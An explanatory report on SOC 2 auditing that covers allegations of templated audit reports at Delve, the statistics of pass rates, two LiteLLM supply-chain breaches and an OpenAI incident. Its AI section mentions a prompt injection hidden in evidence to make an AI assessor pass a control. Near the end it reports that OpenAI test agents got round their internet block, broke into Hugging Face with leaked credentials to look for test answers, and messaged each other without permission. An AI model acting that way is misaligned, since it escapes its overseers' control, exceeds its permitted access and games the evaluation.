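If each company had a 95% chance of losing no customers during a three-month audit period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about one in 600,000. Even if each company's chance were 99%, the combined chance would be only 7%. The statement was almost certainly part of a template, written before anyone had checked the individual companies.

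The 259 drafts do not amount to 259 completed audits. Some were tests of the software, filled with random letters, and at least one company appeared more than once. The drafts also don't show whether auditors later replaced the standard results with their own findings.

DeepDelver replies that the final reports didn't change from the drafts. They compared the draft and final reports of the company Ziina and found that the only difference was a digital signature. They say the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet. If so, hundreds of companies received reports with standard results. An auditor could still have done real tests and kept the standard wording, but that wording includes a statement that no customer had left, which would almost certainly be false for some of the companies.

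DeepDelver also examined 322 trust pages, the public web pages where Delve's customers list their security measures. All but one showed the same 51 controls. This could be because the companies chose the same set of controls, as many do. DeepDelver also says that a new customer could publish the page, with every control marked complete, before doing any work. If that is true, the page could show a 100% pass rate before anyone had tested the controls.

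### Delve's reply

Delve says it collects information from customers and gives auditors access to the evidence, but doesn't conduct audits or issue reports. It says independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final report. Customers, it says, can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, whose firms also work with other compliance platforms.

Delve attributes the similarities between reports to standardization. It says that most platforms let customers adopt a fixed set of controls based on standards from the AICPA, ISO and others, and that its report templates come from the auditors. It describes the board minutes and policies as starting points that customers are responsible for reviewing and changing.

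The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quotes a video in which Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". They said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context. But how the writer obtained the files doesn't determine whether they are genuine. In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik acknowledged that Delve had accidentally made public a document linking to draft audit reports.

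Much of Delve's reply is plausible. Two companies that use the same cloud provider and controls will have similar reports, and an auditor may describe the same test in the same words. But standard controls don't explain why hundreds of drafts already contained the same results, and Delve doesn't address this in its reply.

Delve says the customer receives a draft before the auditor tests the controls. The two sides therefore agree on the order and mainly dispute whether the auditors then did the tests. The best evidence would be the audit firms' working papers, which should show which employees and records they sampled, what they looked at and when.

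### Re-audits, investors and lawsuits

In early April, Delve announced changes. Infinity Compliance reports that Kaushik apologized publicly and offered every customer a free re-audit and penetration test. According to UDLAP, a Mexican university that summarized TechCrunch's reporting, Delve also removed substandard audit firms from its network, and Kaushik said the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Delve thereby conceded that some of the auditors were not good enough, but not that it had fabricated anything.

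If a new auditor, chosen by someone other than Delve, found serious problems at 40 of 100 re-audited companies, the earlier reports would look unreliable. Some companies may have improved or got worse since the original audits, so the auditor would also need to check records from that period.

Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Kocalar as saying the two companies had "parted ways". Investors can drop a company because of bad publicity, so the removal is weak evidence about the audits.

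Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had taken formal action as of April 4, 2026. No later charge or official finding appears to be public, although an investigation could be under way in private.

Delve faces at least one lawsuit. People whose data was exposed in a breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, brought several suits. One names Delve and its customer Berrie AI, the maker of LiteLLM, as well as Mercor, according to what appears to be a Business Insider article carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. Compliance Hub describes another that names only Mercor. The complaint against Delve cites the whistleblower's claims, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

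### What a pass is worth if everyone passes

Suppose 1,000 companies seek a SOC 2 report, of which 600 are secure and 400 are not. Count a favorable opinion as a pass. How much a pass tells a buyer depends on how often each kind of company gets one:

odds of being secure after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of secure companies ÷ pass rate of insecure companies)

| Secure companies that pass | Insecure companies that pass | Share of passing companies that are secure |
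|---|---|---|
| 600 (100%) | 400 (100%) | 60% |
| 588 (98%) | 392 (98%) | 60% |
| 588 (98%) | 200 (50%) | 75% |
| 588 (98%) | 40 (10%) | 94% |

In the top two rows, both kinds of company pass equally often, so the odds don't change and a buyer learns nothing about the company's security from the report.

A very high overall pass rate limits what even an excellent auditor can tell a buyer. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 companies pass. Even if all ten that fail are insecure, only 60.6% of the companies that pass are secure, compared with 60% of all 1,000. If every company passes, the share of secure companies among those that pass is still 60%.

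However, an auditor that has never failed anyone isn't necessarily lenient. Companies often fix problems before the examination, and those that can't may give up or postpone it. Suppose 300 of the 400 insecure companies drop out after an honest auditor tells them what they would have to fix. The remaining 700 all pass, and 86% of them are secure, up from 60% of the original group, so the audit has helped buyers without failing anyone.

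Buyers need to know how many companies started the process but never got a report, and how often the auditor recorded exceptions. The alleged claim that auditors had never flagged a problem with Delve's process is more worrying than a record without failures. Exceptions are common even in favorable SOC 2 reports, so a large set of reports without any would suggest that the auditor wasn't checking carefully.

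One lenient auditor can also make other auditors' reports less useful if buyers can't tell which auditors are lenient. Suppose most auditors pass 98% of secure companies and 10% of insecure ones, but one auditor, with 100 of the 1,000 clients, passes every client. If its clients are typical, the share of passing companies that are insecure rises from 6% to 11%. If its clients are all insecure companies that chose it because it is lenient, the share rises to 18%.

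### Fees and referrals

The audited company usually pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid reporting problems. This pressure can be much stronger when a software vendor refers clients to the auditor, because upsetting the vendor may lose the auditor hundreds of referrals instead of one client's fee. The vendor can also sell its software more easily if its customers pass.

Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* describes contract terms that can threaten an auditor's independence. Some vendors sell the audit as part of a package and set its price. Others set deadlines for the auditor, claim the right to observe the audit, or charge the auditor for access to the evidence. Non-disparagement clauses may stop an auditor from telling the client about problems with the software. The AICPA's ethics code requires auditors to set their own fees and to decline the work if they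 can't deal with a serious threat to their independence. Promising a "100% pass rate" may also break the code's advertising rules, even if the vendor makes the promise on the auditor's behalf.

DeepDelver says Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2 but eventually offered it for $6,000, with ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the whole $6,000 went to the penetration test, it would pay only $30 an hour and leave nothing for the software or the two audits. DeepDelver says their company got only an automated scan instead of the test. This is one anonymous customer's account, but any buyer could do the same calculation on a suspiciously low offer.

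Auditors also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their licence, and clients may leave if buyers stop accepting their reports. These incentives work only if someone notices bad reports. Chio argues that once a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on". In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large companies accepted the report without reading it.

The audited company may suffer more than the auditor if a report turns out to be worthless. KPMG notes that when an auditor breaches independence rules, the audited organization's report loses credibility. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that, if the allegations are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect real testing.

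### Peer review, accreditation and raw evidence

In peer review, other accountants check an audit firm's work. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) says firms enrolled in its program need a review every three years. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points out that anyone can look up a firm's status in an AICPA database. It also suggests requesting the firm's latest peer review report and asking about any relationship with a software vendor.

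In May 2026, the AICPA told reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy, reviewers will often compare about five SOC 2 examinations if a firm's timelines look unreasonable or there are other warning signs. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests may show that the firm did not adapt its work to each client. If so, the reviewers should find that the work did not meet professional standards, and the firm may have to change its procedures or let an outsider review its completed work.

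Comparing five reports would quickly expose a template like the one DeepDelver describes, but it is less likely to expose a firm that fabricates only some of its audits. If one report in ten is fabricated, a random sample of five has a 59% chance of including no fabricated reports. Reviewers also need to see the working papers, because a report with original wording can describe tests that never happened. And peer review doesn't cover people who sign reports without being licensed or enrolled in the program, though Journal of Accountancy quotes Pawlicki as saying that doing so violates state law.

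The accreditation services that oversee ISO certifiers give buyers some assurance that a certifier is competent and follows proper procedures, but they don't repeat every audit. SOC 2 relies instead on accountants' licences and peer review. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is also considering a quality badge for firms that do SOC work. The badge would be useful only if the AICPA were willing to revoke it.

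A large customer can also ask for the underlying evidence. DeepDelver writes that their company lost deals when buyers wanted to see the penetration test report and the latest risk assessment. These are good requests because a company that did the work can easily answer them. But evidence can be weak or misleading. DeepDelver says employees uploaded screenshots as proof that their laptops were secure, and the screenshots showed neither a username nor a device number. Such a screenshot could come from any laptop, and the employee could change the settings back a minute later.

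Companies have good reasons to restrict access to raw evidence. The leaked drafts included signatures and diagrams of internal systems, which could help an attacker. A buyer could instead choose a few controls, such as key revocation, and watch the company demonstrate them on a video call.

### AI agents that collect or judge evidence

Delve marketed its product as AI that would do the tedious work of compliance. DeepDelver claims the product contained hardly any AI, and that only 14 of its integrations connected to another service to collect data. Delve says it supports more than 120 "automated integrations and subservices", so the two sides may be counting different things.

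DeepDelver did use Delve's AI to answer security questionnaires from potential buyers, and it answered about 70% of the questions. According to DeepDelver, the AI relied on the company's standard policies and so told buyers that the company had done a 200-hour penetration test and regularly practised restoring its backups. The company had done neither, so false claims in unread policies reached buyers as apparently specific answers.

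An AI agent with access to the company's real systems could do much better. To check key revocation, an auditor might sample five of twelve incidents, while an agent could check all twelve and compare the tickets with the server logs. It could also repeat the check daily, which would help with certificates that go out of date. The auditor would still have to confirm that the agent had access to every relevant system and that nobody had altered the logs.

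AI also makes audit reports easier to fabricate and the fabrication harder to detect. The drafts attracted suspicion because they contained the same sentences and mistakes. A current language model could easily write 494 different reports, with different board minutes and plausible test results for each company. Reviewers who compare five such reports might find nothing wrong. Original wording used to be modest evidence that someone had worked on a report, but it no longer is.

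If an AI agent judges the evidence, its independence depends partly on who controls it. A vendor that earns more when customers pass could adjust the agent's instructions until more of them do. An agent that serves thousands of companies can also make the same mistake at all of them. A dishonest company could hide a prompt injection in a document that tells the agent to mark the control as effective. The AI assessor in Bhaladhare's thesis was stricter than two people about a claim with no supporting documents, but that strictness doesn't help against a convincing forgery.

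Journal of Accountancy notes in its coverage of AI tools that automating the work doesn't remove the need for a human auditor. But an accountant's signature may mean little if they have no time to check the agent's work. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and signs 1,000 reports has two hours for each. According to an automated summary of Delve's April statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, the company stopped all automation that interacted with audits.

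Buyers could ask for the auditor or AI agent to be tested. An independent tester could prepare 50 sets of evidence with serious faults, such as forged minutes or a missing revocation log, and mix them with genuine ones. If the auditor or agent rejected all 50, the 95% upper bound on its pass rate for faults of this kind would be about 6%. If it also passed 98% of the sound companies, a pass would multiply the odds that a company was free of such faults by at least about 17. If it approved all 50, its passes would be no evidence that those faults were absent, whether the cause was dishonesty, haste or a badly designed agent.

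## Breaches at certified AI companies

Berrie AI, which reportedly used Delve, had two serious security breaches in 2026 and announced a new audit report between them. It trades under the name of its product, LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's software to AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) points out that the gateway can hold a user company's keys for every provider that company uses, so a thief who gets in can steal many keys at once. According to data from Wiz, the cloud-security company where Shriki works, about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM.

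### A compromised security scanner

Software companies usually test, package and publish new versions through an automated system called a pipeline. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, says attackers published malicious versions of the tool on 19 March 2026. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain what they believe happened next.

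LiteLLM had not pinned the scanner Trivy to a particular version, and its pipeline ran a malicious one. All the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read LiteLLM's long-lived credentials for publishing software, even though it did not need them. On 24 March the attackers used these credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software.

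The malicious versions sent stolen passwords and keys to an internet address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined the versions after about 40 minutes, partly through luck. TechInformed reports that a researcher at FutureSearch, which says it first alerted PyPI, found that a bug in the malware had caused the crash that exposed it. Even so, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the two versions may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

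The malicious packages did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the image used pinned components and did not rely on those packages. LiteLLM already pinned components in its product, but not the scanner in its pipeline. An auditor who tested pinning only in the product could honestly have recorded that the control worked.

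TechInformed, citing TechCrunch, reports that Delve had handled the SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification that LiteLLM was advertising at the time. Delve's audits are disputed, so the March breach is weak evidence of what a careful auditor would have missed. It isn't clear that any auditor had looked at the pipeline.

### The new SOC 2 report

Six days after the breach, LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia wrote that the company would work with Vanta, which sells compliance software, and was looking for independent auditors.

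In *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, dated 8 September, LiteLLM says an independent auditor validated its recertification, but doesn't name the auditor, the period examined or the systems in scope. It refers customers to its Trust Center for the report itself. Without those details, outsiders can't tell which of LiteLLM's controls the auditor tested.

The announcement says that the new report "completes the recertification", but the March plan also included ISO/IEC 27001. In late November, LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* listed only a SOC 2 Type II report in answer to a question about audits and certificates. In March, the company's data-security page had also offered an ISO/IEC 27001 report. LiteLLM may be getting a new ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, but customers shouldn't assume it already has one.

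### A leaked key that still worked

The second breach began with a mistake in May that led to a malicious release of LiteLLM five months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by Wang (2026), an engineer at LiteLLM, explains how this happened.

On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked. But nobody revoked the master key, and on 10 October, 136 days after the file was published, an attacker used it to enter the tool.

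The tool's agents were meant to propose changes to the code LiteLLM keeps on the website GitHub, so LiteLLM had given the tool an access token, which works much like a key. A token that allowed only such proposals would have been enough, but this one came from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker copied it and gained control of all the company's code repositories. Multi-factor authentication, which is effective against stolen passwords, did not help because GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the extra check.

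The attacker used the owner's token to run programs in LiteLLM's pipeline that collected more tokens, including those of two engineers. The attacker then tried to make the pipeline build its releases from a malicious copy of the code. Strict approval rules initially blocked this change, but the owner's token could override them, so the attacker disabled them.

Publishing a release required another approval. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

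LiteLLM's pipeline published the malicious version on 21 October. It stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes and in LiteLLM's Docker registry for about an hour longer. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same software repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could reach. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

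### Why the repairs after March were not enough

After the March breach, LiteLLM replaced the exposed credentials, divided its pipeline into isolated parts and began signing releases so users could check their origin. These were sensible responses to an attacker who had apparently bypassed the pipeline and uploaded files to PyPI.

In October, the attacker used LiteLLM's own pipeline to release a malicious version. LiteLLM later acknowledged that the pipeline had "built, signed and published" it. The signature was genuine, but it only showed that the release came from this pipeline, which the attacker controlled.

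On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM said the attacker had to defeat "multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of this first account were inaccurate or incomplete. Wang's account suggests that the controls weren't very independent, because the owner's token let the attacker both steal the engineers' tokens and turn off the approval rules.

### What an ordinary audit would have checked

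All six main failures involve matters that conventional security audits commonly cover, although each company's choice of controls determines the details.

| Failure | Would an ordinary audit include it? | How an auditor could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpinned scanner (March) | Partly, under supplier management | The auditor checks that scans take place, not which version of the scanner runs |
| Shared pipeline environment (March) | Yes, under access control, if the pipeline is in scope | The auditor reviews what people can access, but not what each program can read |
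| Long-lived release credentials (March) | Yes, under key management | The company's policy sets no expiry date for credentials that programs use |
| Unrevoked master key (October) | Yes, under key management or incident response | The exposure falls outside the period, scope or sample |
| Owner's token in an experimental tool (October) | Yes, under access control | The auditor reviews the owner's account but not the tokens it has issued |
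| Relaxed release approval (October) | Yes, under change control | The company relaxes the rule after the audit |

The attackers got in through the scanner, a security control that audits normally count in a company's favor. SOC 2 has a criterion for managing suppliers, CC 9.2, which an auditor can use to report weaknesses in how a company vets them. But a small free tool inside a pipeline may never appear on a company's list of suppliers.

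The leaked master key is almost exactly what a key-revocation control is meant to catch. If it had been one of twelve exposures on the company's list and the auditor had sampled five, the chance of selecting it would have been 42%. Even then, the auditor might have seen that staff had quickly removed the file. Wang mentions several exposed keys but doesn't say whether any besides the master key stayed active, so an auditor who checked just one key from the file could have picked a different one. Trying every key would have immediately shown that the master key still worked.

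The owner's token would have been easier to overlook. If the auditor had checked whether each staff member had the right permissions, the auditor would have found nothing wrong with the owner's. To find the weakness, the auditor would have needed a list of active tokens and where LiteLLM stored them.

A test of release approvals might have counted the malicious release as a pass. Under the relaxed rule, the records would show that one engineer's account had started the release and another's had approved it. An auditor who read only the records would have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the auditor would have had to ask the two engineers whether they remembered the release.

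Detecting these failures did not require AI-specific criteria. Tests for prompt injection or data poisoning would not have prevented either breach, so gaps in AI standards can't explain them. AI did play a part, since LiteLLM had put the token in the tool for AI agents to use, and the thieves were interested in access to AI models. But limiting a program's permissions is an old security rule that applies whether or not the program contains a language model.

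### What the September report could have covered

The period the auditor examined must have ended before LiteLLM announced the report, so the report can't cover the October events in this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Attackers publish two malicious versions |
| 30 March | LiteLLM announces its recertification plan |
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key |
| 8 September | LiteLLM announces the new SOC 2 report |
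| 10 October | An attacker uses the master key |
| Week of 21 October | LiteLLM relaxes its release approval |
| 21 October | The attacker publishes a malicious version |

The auditor can't have tested the relaxed approval rule, because LiteLLM introduced it about six weeks after announcing the report. Even if the report accurately described the device in LiteLLM's office, a customer who read it on 21 October would have relied on a safeguard that was no longer in place. The change may not have affected the outcome. Wang notes that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, but that using two engineers' tokens attracted less attention.

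The auditor could have found the exposed key, but only if the audit had the right period and scope. A period from April to June would have included the exposure on 27 May, but one from June to August would have begun five days after it. In the second case, the auditor's list of incidents might have left out the exposure, even though the key worked throughout the period. Auditors can catch such cases by asking which revocations were still outstanding when the period began.

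If the report covered only LiteLLM's hosted service, as METR's covered only its production platform, it may also have left out the experimental agent tool and perhaps the pipeline that publishes the downloadable software. Yet in both breaches, people who installed the software from PyPI were at risk. A customer with access to the report can check whether its system description includes the pipeline and the company's GitHub accounts.

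### Settings that belong to the customer

Many organisations run LiteLLM on their own servers. A SOC 2 report on LiteLLM covers the company's controls but doesn't show whether a customer has configured the gateway safely.

In September 2026, Wiz published a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM installations reachable over the internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) either accepted the default master key or required no authentication. An intruder could use one of these to run AI models at its owner's expense. Wiz also found a flaw that let anyone with administrator access run programs on the server. LiteLLM has since fixed the flaw, but customers have to install the update.

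The 9.6% is a share of public installations. The scan could not detect gateways behind a firewall, and organisations that use one are probably more careful on average, so the share among all installations is likely to be lower. Some of the 295 may have been tests or decoys with nothing worth stealing. Wiz sells products that find such weaknesses and benefits from the publicity, but its scan examined actual systems, so it is better evidence than a survey of security managers.

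The supplier shares the blame with the customer for an open gateway. LiteLLM used to give every user administrator access if the customer had not set up authentication. A supplier can prevent many of these mistakes by requiring the customer to choose a key before the software will start. An audit of the supplier could check for this requirement, even though it can't cover each customer's settings.

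Wiz found that the part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools accepted any token, even a single character, as proof of identity, so correct settings alone would not have kept attackers out. It confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public installations and saw attackers exploiting it. A customer's own auditor would therefore need to check the gateway's version as well as its configuration.

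A supplier's own test results can be misleading. In late November, LiteLLM's security page listed its vulnerability scans as "Passing", with no high-severity or critical flaws. The page linked to an archived check, so the result may have been old. That same month, LiteLLM announced that the security firm Trail of Bits had finished looking for vulnerabilities in its code and that fixes would follow over three to four weeks. Both statements can be true, because an automated scanner mostly looks for flaws already catalogued, whereas Trail of Bits looked for new ones and also examined reports from independent researchers.

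### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

An audit can also leave out what a company's own models do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring the agents' hacking skills, with weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents were not supposed to have internet access, but they got online through an internal service. They then used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, largely to look for answers to the test, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

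OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or the operation of its products. A SOC 2 report covering only those products could have remained accurate throughout, because the agents escaped from a research environment. But at Hugging Face, the agents reached servers that ran its live platform, and a report on that platform would be more likely to cover those servers. Judging whether certification failed would require knowing which certificates the two companies held in July and which systems those certificates covered.

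Auditing the test environment would not necessarily have exposed the danger. An auditor who checked whether the agents had direct internet access could have found it switched off. That control may have worked for ordinary programs, but the agents looked for a way around it and found one. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the internal service and blocked one route that the agents had exploited, but by 8 July the agents were online again. An auditor who read the ticket for the first repair might have recorded the repair as complete.

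An ordinary audit might have been more useful for examining how OpenAI handled warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with the security incident in early July did not understand the significance of these messages. Auditors routinely ask how staff report incidents and who decides what to do about them, and they could ask the same about strange behaviour by a model.

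An agent that can run programs needs much the same scrutiny as an employee with access to the system. An auditor could ask what the agent can access, who can stop it, and whether anyone has tried to make it escape. If the audit covers only the company's staff and products, the auditor might not ask these questions about an internal model.

Regulators can investigate matters outside an audit's scope. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* reports that 15 US state attorneys general asked OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the incident. They wrote that the company may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

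### What a single incident can show

The October attack on LiteLLM shows that a company with a recent SOC 2 report can still be breached, provided that the report was as LiteLLM described it. The details of the attack also show how such a company can end up distributing malicious software.

It doesn't show whether the auditor did a bad job. That depends on what happened to the exposed key during the audit:

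- If the period or scope excluded the key, the audit was too narrow to catch the problem.
- If LiteLLM left the exposure off its list of incidents, the auditor may have relied on incomplete evidence.
- If the exposure was on the list but not in the sample, the auditor may simply have been unlucky.
- If the auditor sampled the exposure and recorded no exception, the test failed to detect a key that still worked.

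A customer who reads the report may be able to rule out some of these explanations. Telling the others apart would require seeing the auditor's working papers.

A few incidents can't establish a breach rate without a count of the companies that weren't breached. Suppose 5,000 AI companies have SOC 2 reports, and a good audit halves the chance of a serious breach from 2% a year to 1%. Audited companies would still have about 50 serious breaches a year, compared with about 100 if audits made no difference. Someone who sees news reports of five of these breaches can't tell whether the audits reduced the total.

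The incidents that reach the news are also unusual. LiteLLM is very widely used, and it published a detailed account of its mistakes. A less popular company could have the same breach without attracting much attention, and a less open one might never explain the cause. If researchers counted only well-documented cases, companies that publish honest accounts would look less secure than companies that keep quiet.

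LiteLLM's two breaches in seven months don't establish a breach rate, even for LiteLLM. The company changed its pipeline after the first breach and began revoking all its tokens after the second, so its risk has probably changed. The published accounts also can't show how many attacks its controls stopped. The approval rules in its release repository blocked the attacker at first, and if the stolen token had belonged to an ordinary engineer, those rules might have prevented the October release.
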